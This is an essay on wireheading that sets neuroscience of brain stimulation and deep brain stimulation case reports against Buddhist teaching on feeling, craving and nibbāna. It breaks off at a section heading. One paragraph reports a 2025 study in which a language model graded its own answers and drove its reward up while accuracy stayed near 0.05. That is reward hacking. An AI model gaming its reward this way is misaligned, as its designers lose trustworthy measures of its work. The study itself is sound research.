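# Wireheading, engineered bliss and the Buddhist distinction between pleasant feeling and liberation

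## What are wireheading, suffering and liberation?

Wireheading means producing pleasure by acting directly on the brain, without the events that normally cause it. The simplest example is an electrode that sends current into the right tissue, and some drugs come close. Buddhism is a family of traditions that goes back to the Buddha, who taught in northern India around the fifth century BCE and presented his teaching as a way to end suffering. Wireheading therefore raises the question of what problem would remain for Buddhism to solve if a device could replace suffering with bliss.

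Hedonism is the view that pleasure is the only thing good in itself for a person, and pain the only thing bad. For a hedonist, a working wireheading device would therefore solve the whole problem of suffering. The usual Buddhist reply is that nearly all of the problem would remain, because the device supplies pleasant feeling without removing the cause of suffering.

Buddhists do not necessarily reject the technology, though. In November 2005 the Dalai Lama, the best-known leader of Tibetan Buddhism, addressed some 14,000 neuroscientists in Washington. According to the Society for Neuroscience's *Dalai Lama Urges that Ethics Be a Guide* (2005), he told them that the primary motive of Buddhist inquiry is the "quest for overcoming suffering". He then said, half-jokingly, that if a small electrical jolt could free him of negative emotion, he would not need to meditate for hours each day, and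 added, "I would be the first patient!" A member of the audience tells the story in Scientific American's *Meditations on the Brain* and attributes the nervous laughter that followed to the memory of lobotomy. The Scientist's *Dalai drama averted* describes the operation as surgery to remove hatred and jealousy. In both accounts, the Dalai Lama was volunteering to have negative emotions removed, which is different from asking for more pleasure, and much of the argument depends on that difference.

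### The word and its two senses

The idea of wireheading comes from laboratory work in the 1950s, when James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would repeatedly press a lever to send current into certain parts of their own brains. People usually credit the word, which came later, to the science fiction writer Larry Niven. In his novella "The Organleggers" (*Galaxy*, January 1969), which later appeared as "Death by Ecstasy", a detective finds an old friend dead of starvation in an armchair, grinning. The friend had become a "current" addict, with an implant that stimulated the pleasure centres of his brain. SFF Remembrance's *Novella Review* (2025) points out that the long death would not have hurt from his point of view.

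It is less certain that the noun "wirehead" occurs in that story. One contributor to the forum thread *Origin of "Wirehead"?* browsed a copy and found only "current addiction", but did find "wirehead" in a 1973 Niven story. Another remembered the word from William Burroughs's *Naked Lunch* (1959). Forum recollections are weak evidence, but the question is minor. Niven's lasting contribution was the image of a person who is blissful and dying at the same time.

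Defenders of engineered happiness think the picture of the man in the armchair is misleading. The advocacy essay *Wirehead Hedonism versus paradise engineering* predicts that abolishing all suffering will be technically feasible within a few centuries. It treats electrodes and drugs as stopgaps. The long-term method is genetic, so that people are born with a high baseline of well-being but still feel better at some times than at others, and remain curious and kind. This version is harder for Buddhists to answer than the man in the armchair, because nobody in it starves or neglects anyone.

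It is also unclear whether wireheading produces pleasure. Contributors to the discussion site LessWrong note some evidence that reward is distinct from pleasure, so most forms of wireheading now proposed might only make a person want to continue. They see no reason why a form that does create pleasure, which the puzzle requires, could not exist.

Researchers in artificial intelligence use the word "wireheading" differently. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) define it as an agent manipulating the apparatus that measures its reward instead of doing the task the reward is meant to encourage. They trained two small language models, using each model's grade for its own answer as its reward. When one of them summarised news articles, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. When an external score set the reward, reward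 and accuracy were both around 0.20.

The experiment involves no claim that the model enjoyed its high marks. In both senses of "wireheading", something normally reached by one route arrives by a shorter one. But the model's designer wanted good summaries and used the reward to measure them, so a high reward for bad summaries is plainly a failure. With people, it is disputed whether pleasure is a measure of something else. Hedonists hold that pleasure is itself the thing worth having, in which case the wirehead misses nothing by having only pleasure. The two senses can also overlap. An optimizer, meaning a system that searches for whatever action scores highest on a stated objective, might wirehead human beings if its objective were to minimise their suffering. From here on, "wireheading" means the brain sense unless stated otherwise.

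### What the Buddhist path is supposed to end

The Pali Canon, the scriptures of the Theravāda school, is the fullest early record of the Buddha's teaching. It is in Pali, an old Indian language related to Sanskrit. Monks and nuns passed it down from memory for generations before scribes wrote it down, by tradition in Sri Lanka in the first century BCE. Its three parts contain monastic rules, discourses (suttas) and a more technical analysis of mind. The discourses matter most here. They fall into five collections, and Bodhi (2009) explains in *The Middle Length Discourses of the Buddha* that the second, the Majjhima Nikāya or Middle Collection, is named for the medium length of its discourses. Historians cannot show that any given sentence is the Buddha's own, so "the Buddha says" here means that these texts attribute the words to him.

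By tradition, the Buddha gave his first discourse to five monks some weeks after his awakening. Its core is the four noble truths: there is suffering, it originates in craving, it ceases when craving ceases, and the way to end it is the eightfold path, which trains a person's conduct, concentration and understanding. Buddhist commentators have long compared these truths to a disease, its cause, its cure and its treatment. The comparison suggests that wireheading is like a painkiller offered to someone with an infection. But for some conditions relief is all a patient wants, and the analogy alone cannot show that suffering is not one of them.

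The *Dhammacakkappavattana Sutta* opens with a warning against two extremes. In Piyadassi Thera's translation on Access to Insight, the Buddha calls indulgence in sense pleasures "low, coarse, the way of ordinary people" and rejects self-mortification as painful and equally unprofitable. The warning against indulgence does not quite amount to a ruling on wireheading, because the middle way allows some intense pleasures. Introducing his own translation, also on Access to Insight, Peter Harvey notes that the Buddha had given up extreme asceticism for a regime that included a healthy body and "calm and joyful altered states of consciousness". A Buddhist who objects to wireheading therefore needs a reason other than the pleasure it produces.

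"Suffering" is the standard but loose translation of dukkha. Dukkha is an everyday Pali word for pain, but in the first noble truth it covers pain, distress and the unsatisfactoriness of whatever does not last. The definition in Pure Dhamma's *MN 141 The Analysis of the Truths* begins with rebirth, old age and death, before sorrow and lamentation. So a person can be subject to dukkha even while enjoying themselves. If dukkha meant only painful feeling, a perfect pleasure device would end it. A sceptic may well suspect that the wider meaning settles in advance whether such a device could end dukkha, and Buddhists need to argue that dukkha in this wider sense is something people have reason to want gone.

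Feeling (vedanā) here means only the pleasant, painful or neutral tone of an experience. Emotions such as grief or anger involve much more. A twinge in the knee has such a tone, and so does a thought about tomorrow, since Buddhists count the mind as a sixth sense. Craving (taṇhā, literally "thirst") is the urge to get something, keep it or be rid of it. The Buddha names craving for sense pleasures, for existence and for non-existence. Feeling conditions craving, partly by activating underlying tendencies (anusaya), which are dormant dispositions to greed, aversion or ignorance. Not every desire is craving, so ending craving need not end motivation. The Pali word chanda can cover the wish to meditate or to help someone, although the texts sometimes use it for greedy desire too.

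Meditation can produce two results that are easily confused, absorption and insight. Absorption (jhāna) is a series of deeply concentrated states, the early ones intensely pleasant and the later ones neutral in feeling. Beyond these the texts place a cessation attainment (nirodha-samāpatti), in which perception and feeling are said to stop temporarily. Insight is direct understanding that experiences are impermanent, unsatisfactory and not a self. Buddhists hold that insight uproots craving, because craving rests on ignorance of these facts. The highest insight is supposed to change a person permanently, whereas absorption ends when the meditator comes out of it.

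Its outcome is nibbāna (Sanskrit nirvāṇa), or liberation. In Dhamma.gift's *Saṁyutta Nikāya*, the wanderer Jambukhadaka asks Sāriputta, one of the Buddha's chief disciples, what nibbāna is. Sāriputta answers, without mentioning pleasure, that it is the destruction of lust, hatred and delusion. The later commentary on the passage disputes the idea that nibbāna is only this destruction, and some disagreement remains. Awakening is the attainment of nibbāna, and a fully awakened person is an arahant. A person can attain nibbāna before death. In a discourse from another collection, also on Dhamma.gift, the Buddha describes nibbāna as apparent in the present life and says that people who have given up delusion no longer experience mental pain and sadness.

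In the traditional view, nibbāna also ends rebirth. Early Buddhists held that craving drives a new life after death, and in the first discourse the Buddha declares that this birth is his last. But they denied that a soul passes from one life to the next. In Reading Faithfully's *The Longer Discourse on the Ending of Craving*, a monk named Sāti takes the Buddha to teach that the same consciousness passes from life to life, and the narrator calls this a harmful misconception. A popular later image is of one lamp lighting another, where the second flame depends on the first but nothing travels between them. A device that works until death would address the whole problem if there is no rebirth, but only a small part of it if thousands of lives follow.

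Buddhists also disagree about the goal. In Theravāda, the main tradition of Sri Lanka, Myanmar and Thailand, the usual aim is to become an arahant, someone free of suffering and rebirth. In Mahāyāna, the broad movement that predominates in East Asia and includes the Dalai Lama's Tibetan tradition, the ideal is the bodhisattva, who seeks to become a buddha in order to free all beings. Many Mahāyāna thinkers describe a nirvāṇa in which the awakened person stays active in the world. The difference is partly one of emphasis, since Theravādins also cultivate compassion and recognise a bodhisattva path, though few take it. Still, whether a device has ended someone's suffering is close to the question a Theravādin would ask, while a Mahāyāna Buddhist would also want to know what that person can now do for others.

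### Five test cases

Real interventions mix several effects, so it is hard to tell which one an objection is aimed at. Five imaginary interventions make this easier. Each works exactly as described and does no bodily harm. None comes from the Buddhist texts or from a laboratory.

- Permanent pleasure: an implant keeps every moment of a person's life intensely pleasant and leaves their dispositions and beliefs as they were.
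- Permanent absorption: a device holds a person in jhāna without a break, although they have never learned to meditate.
- Permanent unconsciousness: a person falls into dreamless sleep, with carers to look after the body, and never wakes.
- Removal of craving without understanding: a procedure stops feelings from giving rise to craving, while the person goes on with ordinary life and learns nothing about why they used to crave.
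- Induced insight: stimulation of the brain brings about the same direct understanding that meditators seek, and craving ends as a result.

Permanent pleasure, absorption and unconsciousness all change what a person feels, or whether they feel anything. Removing craving addresses the origin of suffering according to the second noble truth. Induced insight also supplies understanding, so the only remaining objection is to how that understanding was produced.

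### Three kinds of objection

People who reject these devices often make different objections in similar words. An empirical objection is that the shortcut wouldn't work as promised. For example, if someone proposes to replace sleep with strong coffee, a friend might object that it will wear off by four o'clock, which longer-lasting coffee would fix.

A constitutive objection to a shortcut is that what it delivers is not the thing in question. Suppose a man who wants to learn French buys a translation app. Even if the app is flawless and every waiter in Lyon understands him, he has not learned French, and no improvement to the app will change that. The weakness of such objections is that they depend on a definition. If the man only ever wanted to order lunch, he has no reason to care that he hasn't learned French.

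An independent objection is that the shortcut violates some other value, even though it achieves the actual goal. For example, a woman who reads her partner's diary to find out whether he is happy does find out, but she betrays his trust by reading it.

The starvation of Niven's addict is an empirical objection to wireheading, which a feeding tube would answer. LessWrong contributors imagine a whole civilisation in bliss while robots feed and maintain it, and they are still troubled by the absence of art, love and scientific discovery. This objection is independent for someone who thinks such things matter in addition to the end of suffering. When the Dalai Lama was asked whether a patient in dire need should have to take antidepressants, he answered "Never forced" in Scientific American, which is also an independent objection.

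Another of his conditions is harder to classify. He approved of such drugs as long as they do not numb the critical faculties, and the version of his offer that opens *Wirehead Hedonism versus paradise engineering* applies a similar condition to the electrode, though the wording of that version is doubtful. He might want a critical mind because intelligence is valuable whether or not anyone suffers, which would make the objection to a duller patient independent. Or he might think that liberation consists partly in seeing clearly. A contented patient who could no longer think would then not be liberated, and the objection would be constitutive. It could also be empirical, if dull people soon become miserable again. Neither account records which he meant.

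## What does direct stimulation of pleasure do to people?

Nobody has built any of the five devices. The closest real cases come from about seventy years of putting electrodes into the brains of animals and patients. The results are stranger than the popular story of a button that delivers bliss.

### Rats that ignored food

James Olds discovered by accident that a rat would seek out electrical stimulation of its brain. In about 1953, as a young psychologist at McGill University in Montreal, he tried to place an electrode in a part of a rat's brain that controls sleep, and missed. According to his own account, in HedWeb's *James Olds*, he gave the rat a mild shock through the electrode whenever it went to one corner of a box, and it kept going back. Soon he could steer it to almost any spot by rewarding each step with a shock. He then withheld food for 24 hours and put the rat in a T-shaped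 runway, with mash at the end of both arms and a shock halfway down one of them. The rat stopped at the halfway point and never went on to the food. According to a National Academy of Sciences memoir (2024), Olds went home and announced that he had made a real discovery.

Olds and Peter Milner, a graduate student in the same laboratory, next let rats control the current. NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* explains that for three hours pressing a lever sent current to the electrode, and for the next thirty minutes the lever did nothing. Olds and Milner measured the share of thirty-second intervals in which a rat pressed at least once. There were 15 rats, according to the revision notes in SimpleStudy's *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*. Four had electrodes in the septal area, near the middle of the forebrain. These rats pressed in 75 to 92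 per cent of intervals with the current on, and in 6 to 21 per cent with it off. A rat with its electrode in the fibres that join the two halves of the brain hardly pressed at all.

In later experiments, described in Olds (1958), *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, rats pressed a lever around 5,000 times an hour to stimulate the back of the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain that helps to regulate hunger and sex. One rat pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again at the same rate. To reach the lever, well-fed rats would cross a grid that shocked their feet, and they put up with far more pain than hungry rats would for food.

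How much the rats pressed the lever depended on where the electrode was, a detail that retellings usually leave out. A rat with a septal electrode pressed about 1,000 times a day whether it had the lever for one hour or the whole day, which Olds took as a sign of genuine satiation. In his earlier experiments, when he switched off the current, the rat pressed about seven times and went to sleep, unlike what one would expect of an addict. A single free shock started it pressing again.

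It isn't even clear that the rats wanted as much current as they could get. Purdue University Fort Wayne's *Stein & Ray (1959) Figure 1* describes an experiment by Stein and Ray in which rats had two levers. Both delivered a burst of stimulation, but one also raised the current slightly and the other lowered it. The rats switched between them for hours and kept the current within a fairly narrow range. A moderate current may have felt best, or a stronger one may have spread into neighbouring tissue where stimulation is unpleasant, as Olds thought happened at some sites.

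### The patients in New Orleans

Most of the early human descriptions of what electrical brain stimulation feels like come from Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University in New Orleans. His project began in 1950, lasted three decades and involved about 100 patients, at first people with schizophrenia (Baumeister, 2000, *The Tulane electrical brain stimulation program*). According to *The Medial Septum as a Potential Target for Treating Brain Disorders*, Heath's patients reported pleasure from septal stimulation, but their illness responded poorly, and infections and seizures were common early on.

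The best-known patient is B-19, a depressed 24-year-old man with epilepsy who agreed to take part while in police custody for possessing marijuana. Heath wanted to make him heterosexual. Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality* reports that Heath gave him a push-button device, which he pressed 1,200 times in one three-hour session, and 900 and 1,500 times on other occasions. He protested whenever the staff took it away. Heath later stimulated his brain while he had sex with a prostitute Heath had paid, and announced that the conversion had worked. The neuropsychologist Elliot Valenstein accused Heath of working without controls and reading what he wanted into the data.

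Consent was a problem in other cases too. *When “altering brain function” becomes “mind control”* (Koivuniemi and Otto, 2014) examines a 1963 experiment in which Heath's group put electrodes into eight structures in a 35-year-old man's brain and let him work a lever and a button. The published report called him "clearly nonnormal" and never mentioned his consent. The science writer Lone Frank defends Heath, arguing that he developed deep brain stimulation three decades before the French researchers who usually get the credit (*The shocking thing about the brain*, proto.life, 2018). That may be right, but the ethical failings also weaken the evidence, because a man in custody whose doctor hopes for a particular result has reasons to say that he feels wonderful.

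In a later case, described in 1986 by Russell Portenoy and colleagues, doctors had placed an electrode in a woman's thalamus, a region deep in the brain that relays sensation, to treat her chronic pain. She found that the current also produced erotic feelings, though never orgasm. At her worst she stimulated herself all day, neglected her family and her hygiene, and developed an ulcer on the finger that turned the dial. She tampered with the device to get more current. At times she begged her relatives to keep it from her, then soon demanded it back.

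### Wanting without liking

Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, argues that the brain has one system for wanting a reward and another for liking it, and that an electrode can drive the wanting without much effect on the liking. This would explain why someone might press a button all day and also beg other people to take it away.

*On the physiology of jouissance* describes the two measurements that the argument starts with. To measure liking, researchers put something in a rat's mouth and watch its face. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. To measure wanting, researchers see how hard the rat will work for a reward.

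Experiments with dopamine, a chemical messenger that journalists often call the pleasure molecule, show that wanting and liking are separate processes. Raising a rat's dopamine makes it run more eagerly towards sweet food, eat more and work harder, and blocking dopamine has the opposite effect. But according to *Reconceptualizing anhedonia*, neither change reliably alters the rat's facial reactions to the taste. Those depend more on small "hotspots" that respond to the brain's own opioids. *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* quotes Berridge and his colleague Terry Robinson, who call the wanting systems "large and robust" and the liking systems "smaller and fragile". So an electrode placed imprecisely is more likely to set off wanting than liking.

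In 1991, Berridge and Valenstein used electrodes to test whether stimulating the hypothalamus makes rats eat more by making them like food more. They chose rats that ate greedily when stimulated and watched their faces as they tasted food. The rats showed no more signs of liking the food with the current on than with it off. If anything, they showed slightly more disgust.

The theory also explains how an addict can want a drug more and more without enjoying it any more than before. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge argue that repeated drug use makes the wanting system more sensitive while liking stays the same or declines. "Wanting" in this sense is a pull towards something, often set off by a cue, and a person can feel it towards things they would rather avoid. It resembles Buddhist craving, but the two ideas have different origins and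 need not describe the same thing.

However, a rat's facial expression when it tastes sugar with the current on shows how much it likes the sugar, not how much it likes the current. Berridge's work shows that frequent lever pressing is poor evidence of pleasure, but it doesn't show that the rats felt none.

### Did the famous patients feel bliss?

B-19 has the best claim to having felt bliss. *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male* (Moan and Heath, 1972) lists pleasure, euphoria, relaxation and confidence among the effects. *Robert Heath* reproduces a passage from the same work in which the researchers describe B-19 as in "almost overwhelming euphoria". But according to Heath's record, the patient himself reported pleasure, alertness, warmth and sexual arousal, which could also describe ordinary enjoyment.

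In *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963), Heath concluded that patients will also press at a high rate "for reasons other than to obtain a pleasurable response". One patient pressed most often for a site that made him feel he was about to recall a memory. He kept pressing to bring the memory into focus, and this frustrated him. A man with narcolepsy, who carried a stimulator for seventeen weeks, favoured a septal button that made him feel he was building up to an orgasm. He could never reach it, and HedWeb's *Toward a Psychocivilized Society* describes him as often impatient and anxious.

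So the famous cases show some pleasure, a great deal of wanting and little bliss, though stimulation can sometimes produce something closer to bliss. Koivuniemi and Otto quote a report on an epileptic patient of the Spanish physiologist José Delgado. The man was normally reserved, but after stimulation of the caudate nucleus, deep in the forebrain, he became friendly, told jokes and sang loudly. The good mood lasted about ten minutes and returned in later sessions, and nothing in the report suggests that he was desperate for more.

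### Euphoria as a side effect

Surgeons now routinely implant electrodes in the brain to treat Parkinson's disease, and more experimentally to treat severe depression and obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). In this treatment, called deep brain stimulation, a device under the skin of the chest supplies the current, and a clinician sets its strength. If the stimulation causes euphoria, clinicians usually regard it as a side effect and turn the current down to remove it.

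Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* retells a case from a 2012 medical paper called "How Happy Is Too Happy?" A 33-year-old German man with OCD and severe anxiety had an electrode in his nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward circuitry, and his neurologist was testing settings after a battery change. At four volts, the man rated his happiness at the top of the scale and had no anxiety. At five volts, he found the feeling fantastic but too much, and his anxiety shot back up. They settled on three. The next day he asked for a slightly higher setting so that he could be a bit happier in the coming weeks, and the neurologist refused.

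This is better evidence of induced happiness than anything from New Orleans, because the man described the feeling itself and could say when it became excessive. He also asked calmly for a modest increase. If the higher setting was safe and left his judgement intact, the ordinary medical view that treatment should stop when the illness is under control was not enough to justify the refusal. The neurologist also needed some view about what happiness is for.

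Stimulation also carries risks. In *Psychiatric disorders after deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus*, a review of studies of Parkinson's patients, euphoria came with grandiosity, insomnia and racing thoughts, and some patients took up gambling or drove dangerously. Clinicians could usually reverse this by reducing the current or moving it to a different contact on the electrode. Seven of the 18 people interviewed for *Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation on the Lived Experience of Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* had milder spells of unusually high spirits after a change in stimulation settings. Most enjoyed them and wished they would last longer than the usual two days or so, though two found them a little excessive.

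Many patients feel no such pleasure. About two-thirds of the contacts on an implanted electrode have no notable effect on mood, according to *Deep brain stimulation programming for intractable obsessive–compulsive disorder*. *Deep Brain Stimulation for Treatment-Resistant Depression* reports that about half of people with severe depression responded to stimulation of the nucleus accumbens. An early study found no significant improvement on questions about the inability to feel, which is surprising if the electrode is in a pleasure centre.

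Recent work has not changed this picture much. *Complications and Ethical Challenges in Neurosurgery for Psychiatric Disorders*, a review from December 2025, treats euphoria as a complication that usually passes. In September 2025, *Long‐Term Efficacy and Resting‐State Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging Changes* described a patient with bipolar disorder who had an electrode in the lateral habenula, a brain region that responds to disappointment and other unpleasant events. The patient had fewer manic episodes, less irritability and steadier emotions. This narrowing of mood swings in both directions is closer to what the Dalai Lama volunteered for than to what Niven imagined.

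### Does the pleasure wear off?

Tolerance means that the same dose has less effect after repeated use. Nerve cells respond to constant stimulation by becoming less sensitive to it or by counteracting it, so the user needs more to feel the same and, when the supply stops, feels worse than before they started. People often assume that tolerance must ruin any pleasure machine.

The evidence on whether the pleasure fades is mixed. Olds's rats kept pressing at the same rate for months. Morphine makes rats more responsive to rewarding stimulation, and *Heroin and its metabolites* cites work in which this effect had not faded after several weeks of increasing doses. Robinson and Berridge say there is very little objective evidence that drug euphoria declines, although clinicians widely believe it does. But lever pressing measures wanting, so the rats may have kept up their pace while enjoying the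 stimulation less and less. The two good days that the OCD patients remembered suggest that people adapt, at least to the pleasant part.

The Qualia Research Institute, a small Californian non-profit that studies conscious experience, treats tolerance as an engineering problem. Its co-founder Andrés Gómez-Emilsson has proposed moving a person through different kinds of euphoria so that none lasts long enough to get stale, and has called for research into drugs that block tolerance. The second idea has some support in rodents, where drugs that block a receptor called NMDA can slow the development of tolerance to morphine's painkilling effect. But in three clinical trials, a pill that combined morphine with one such drug, dextromethorphan, did not relieve pain better than morphine alone or reduce tolerance. Nobody has tested whether either approach would sustain pleasure for years.

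### Gradients of well-being

David Pearce, the British philosopher who proposes the genetic programme in *Wirehead Hedonism versus paradise engineering*, thinks constant maximum pleasure is the wrong goal. A person who felt equally wonderful about everything would have no reason to prefer one thing to another, or to take their hand off a hot stove. He therefore proposes a high but varying baseline, which he describes as "gradients" of well-being. Suppose someone's mood now ranges from minus 10 to plus 10. Genetic change could raise that range to between plus 70 and plus 90. The person could still learn from bad news, but even their worst day would be better than their best day now.

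Pearce's view depends on whether pain and distress guide behavior by being unpleasant or only by being worse than the alternative. If a drop in well-being from ninety to seventy motivates as well as a drop from ten to minus ten, suffering isn't needed to carry the information. Chess gives his view some support, because a player who is enjoying a game will work hard to avoid a bad move without suffering at any point. But mistakes in chess do little harm, while the pain of a broken ankle has to stop someone from walking on it.

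The case of Jo Cameron, a retired Scottish teacher, comes closer to a test. In her mid-sixties she had a hand operation that most people find very painful, and needed almost no painkillers. Her anaesthetist referred her to geneticists, and in 2019 James Cox and colleagues at University College London reported that she had two unusual genetic variants. The variants reduce the activity of FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a natural substance that acts on some of the same receptors as cannabis. She scored zero on standard questionnaires for anxiety and depression. She had raised children and held a job without knowing that she was unusual.

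Cameron shows that a person can have very little pain or anxiety and still be kind, busy and interested in things, unlike Niven's addict. But her condition may have drawbacks. She has often burned herself and noticed only when she smelled the burn, her hip had badly deteriorated before anyone knew, and she is forgetful. She is also only one case, and the evidence that she suffers little is stronger than the evidence that she feels great bliss. Her condition may not be easy to reproduce either, since a drug that blocks FAAH did no better than placebo against arthritis pain.

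### What a perfect device would have to do

Engineers may fix many of these problems. Focused ultrasound, which some researchers already use to aid meditation, can reach deep tissue without surgery. Objections based on wound infections are empirical and will probably get weaker every year.

A perfect device would have to raise liking, and users would have to say the experience was good when asked, whether or not they felt an urge to continue. The pleasure would have to last for decades without larger doses, and it could not impair memory or judgement, for example by leading users to gamble away their savings. Users would have to choose the device freely, as B-19 arguably did not, and be able to switch it off without a crash. They would also need some protection from injury. Permanently blissful users would need carers and alarms, while Pearce's gradients would let people look after themselves.

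The imaginary implant that gives permanent pleasure meets the first of these conditions by definition. Even if it met the others too, its user would still have every habit of grasping and resentment they had before the operation.

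## Why does pleasant feeling lead to craving?

Early Buddhists traced suffering to people's habitual responses to feelings, including pleasant ones. If those responses stay the same, more pleasure does not end the suffering and may make it worse.

This account is part of dependent origination, the teaching that suffering arises through a series of conditions, each depending on the one before. The series usually has twelve members, from ignorance to ageing and death. In the middle, contact leads to feeling, feeling to craving, and craving to clinging, as the Buddha explains in *An Analysis of Dependent Co-arising*.

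### From contact to clinging

Suppose a man cooks dinner for some friends, and one of them tells him the soup is wonderful. His ear, the sound and his hearing of it come together, and Buddhists call this meeting contact. Another contact follows when his mind takes in what the words mean. With contact comes feeling, here a pleasant one, which is not yet a problem. Craving begins when he wants to hear the praise again, so he asks the others what they think. It becomes clinging when he starts to rely on their praise, believing that he is a good cook and that his friends ought to notice. Because he now relies on it, he is hurt when the next friend asks for the salt.

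In BuddhaDust's *Saṃyutta Nikāya*, the Buddha lists four things that people cling to: sense pleasures, views, rules and vows, and a doctrine of self. The cook's picture of himself resembles the last, in an everyday form. *Pleasure, Desire, and Welfare in Buddhist and Hindu Texts* (Framarin and Harris, 2021) quotes the eighth-century Buddhist poet Śāntideva, who compared his own mind when he lost praise to a child wailing over a ruined sandcastle.

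An electrode can produce pleasant feeling without the soup or the friends. It is hard to say whether it also bypasses contact, since the texts have no category for current applied to the brain. The answer matters little here, because the cook's trouble starts after the pleasant feeling has arisen, and people can want more of a pleasant feeling whatever caused it.

In this teaching, a condition may be necessary for something without being enough to produce it. Craving needs feeling, but feeling can occur without craving, just as oxygen can be present without fire. The German-born monk Nyanaponika writes in *Contemplation of Feeling* that there is "no inherent necessity" for craving to follow. He points to the many faint impressions that people register each day as slightly pleasant or unpleasant and then forget. Since the process can stop at feeling by itself, he argues, a mindful person can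 also stop it there on purpose, even when the feeling is strong. This is a large step, because strong feelings are much harder to ignore than faint ones, and Nyanaponika relies on the experience of meditators to justify it.

### A tendency for each feeling

The texts use underlying tendencies to explain why the cook goes from enjoying one compliment to needing another. The main source is a conversation between the nun Dhammadinnā and the layman Visākha. In Reading Faithfully's *The Shorter Elaboration*, she tells him that a tendency to greed underlies pleasant feeling, a tendency to aversion underlies painful feeling, and a tendency to ignorance underlies neutral feeling. Visākha reports this to the Buddha, who says he would have answered in exactly the same way.

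The Buddha says that even a newborn baby, who has no idea yet of sense pleasures, has a dormant tendency to greed. Whatever activates a dormant tendency can also strengthen it. In *The Six Sextets*, he says that greed takes hold when a person relishes a pleasant feeling, welcomes it or holds on to it, and that aversion takes hold when a person in pain grieves and beats their breast.

The Buddha then says that nobody can end suffering here and now without abandoning greed for pleasant feeling, aversion to painful feeling and ignorance about neutral feeling. The translation from the Buddhist publisher Pariyatti calls ending suffering without doing so "impossible". This is the most direct statement against wireheading in these texts, because it implies that a device that provides pleasure but leaves those tendencies in place cannot end suffering in the Buddha's sense, however good it feels.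 But it is a statement of doctrine, and a hedonist will want a reason for it.

Someone might also ask for less than bliss, such as an implant that could keep them in an even, comfortable state with little to be greedy for. The idea has some Buddhist support. In a discourse published on Dhamma.gift, the layman Pañcakaṅga insists to the monk Udāyī that the Buddha taught only two feelings, pleasant and painful, and counted neutral feeling as a peaceful and subtle kind of pleasure. The Buddha later accepts both this count and the one that treats neutral feeling as a third kind.

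Dhammadinnā is less encouraging about neutral feeling, which she says is pleasant for someone who has knowledge and painful for someone who lacks it. Since neutral feeling is by definition not painful, she probably means that a person who does not understand it is in a bad position even while nothing hurts. A passenger on a quiet train, for example, may believe he is at peace, but when the train stops in a tunnel for forty minutes, he finds that he was only comfortable. *An Analysis of the Six Sense-Media* attributes this sort of calm to a "foolish, deluded person", and a note to the translation describes it as usually a dull spot in the middle of the search for pleasure. According to a verse that Nyanaponika translates, people can cling to neutral feeling too.

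So a contentment implant would fail by this standard as surely as a bliss implant, and its failure might be harder to notice, because comfortable people lack the reason that people in pain have to look into what is wrong. But if the contentment never ended, the user might reasonably wonder what they had missed.

### Pleasures that do not feed greed

When Visākha asks whether greed underlies all pleasant feeling, Dhammadinnā says it does not. Her example is the first absorption, in which a meditator withdraws from sense pleasures and feels rapture and bliss. She also describes a painful feeling without aversion, which is the sadness of someone who longs for liberation but has not reached it.

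Her wording suggests that the pleasure of absorption is harmless in itself. On a stricter reading, given in a note to *The Shorter Set of Questions & Answers*, the meditator is free of greed for pleasant feeling only after using absorption as a basis for the understanding that makes someone an arahant. The commentary places this freedom at the stage just before arahantship. On both stricter readings, the meditator's understanding makes the pleasure safe, so a device that supplied only the pleasure would not have the same effect.

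In *At Kīṭāgiri*, the Buddha judges a pleasant feeling by whether it makes unskilful qualities, such as greed and hatred, grow or shrink. He has given up eating at night and recommends that his monks do the same. One group refuses, saying that they eat in the evening, in the morning and during the day, and feel light, strong and comfortable. They ask why they should give up a benefit they can see for one that may come later. This is a good hedonist argument, and the Buddha does not dispute that they feel well. He tells the monks to abandon pleasant feelings that make unskilful qualities grow and to "enter & remain in" those that make them shrink. He applies the same test to painful and neutral feelings.

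This test is about how a pleasure affects a person's character, so a pleasure does not fail it just because a machine produced it. If an implant made people less greedy and more patient, the Buddha's stated reason for abandoning pleasures would not apply to it. But asking users how good they felt would not show whether the implant had this effect.

Buddhists often distinguish worldly pleasure (sāmisa, literally "with bait") from unworldly pleasure (nirāmisa, "without bait"). *An Analysis of the Six Sense-Media* similarly distinguishes happiness based on the household life from happiness based on renunciation. The first comes from getting agreeable things or remembering that one once had them, and the second comes from seeing clearly that all such things change and fade. A collector might recognise the second kind when he realises that he no longer needs to own a painting.

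Distress and equanimity also come in household and renunciation kinds, which across the six senses makes thirty-six emotions. The Buddha tells his monks to use the happiness based on renunciation to give up household happiness, and then to use equanimity to give up the happiness based on renunciation too. Unworldly pleasure is therefore only a stage on the path. The permanent pleasure implant looks worldly by this standard, because it leaves the user's beliefs unchanged and gives no understanding of change. It would also remove the longing for liberation that Dhammadinnā described, at least as a form of sadness.

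In a discourse published on Access to Insight, the Buddha compares how two people respond to the same pleasure. An untrained person becomes infatuated with it. When it stops and pain follows, he grieves and beats his breast, because the pleasure had "invaded his mind and remained". A trained disciple feels the same pleasure and the same pain afterwards, but without the infatuation or the grief. Commentators credit this to insight, because the disciple already understood that the pleasure would not last.

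The Buddha tells Saccaka, a Jain debater, that no feeling has been able to invade his mind since he left home. Saccaka suggests that the Buddha may never have had a feeling strong enough to do so. The Buddha answers that he held his breath until he felt as if strong men were roasting him over embers, and starved until he could feel his spine through his belly. He then remembered sitting under a rose-apple tree as a boy, in a state of absorption, and asked himself why he was afraid of a pleasure that had nothing to do with sensuality. He started eating again and entered absorption, and he says that this pleasure did not invade his mind either. The story's value as evidence depends on how accurately people remembered it as they passed it down. Saccaka's question could also be raised again today, since an electrode might one day produce pleasure stronger than anything a meditator has felt.

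### The leper and the fire

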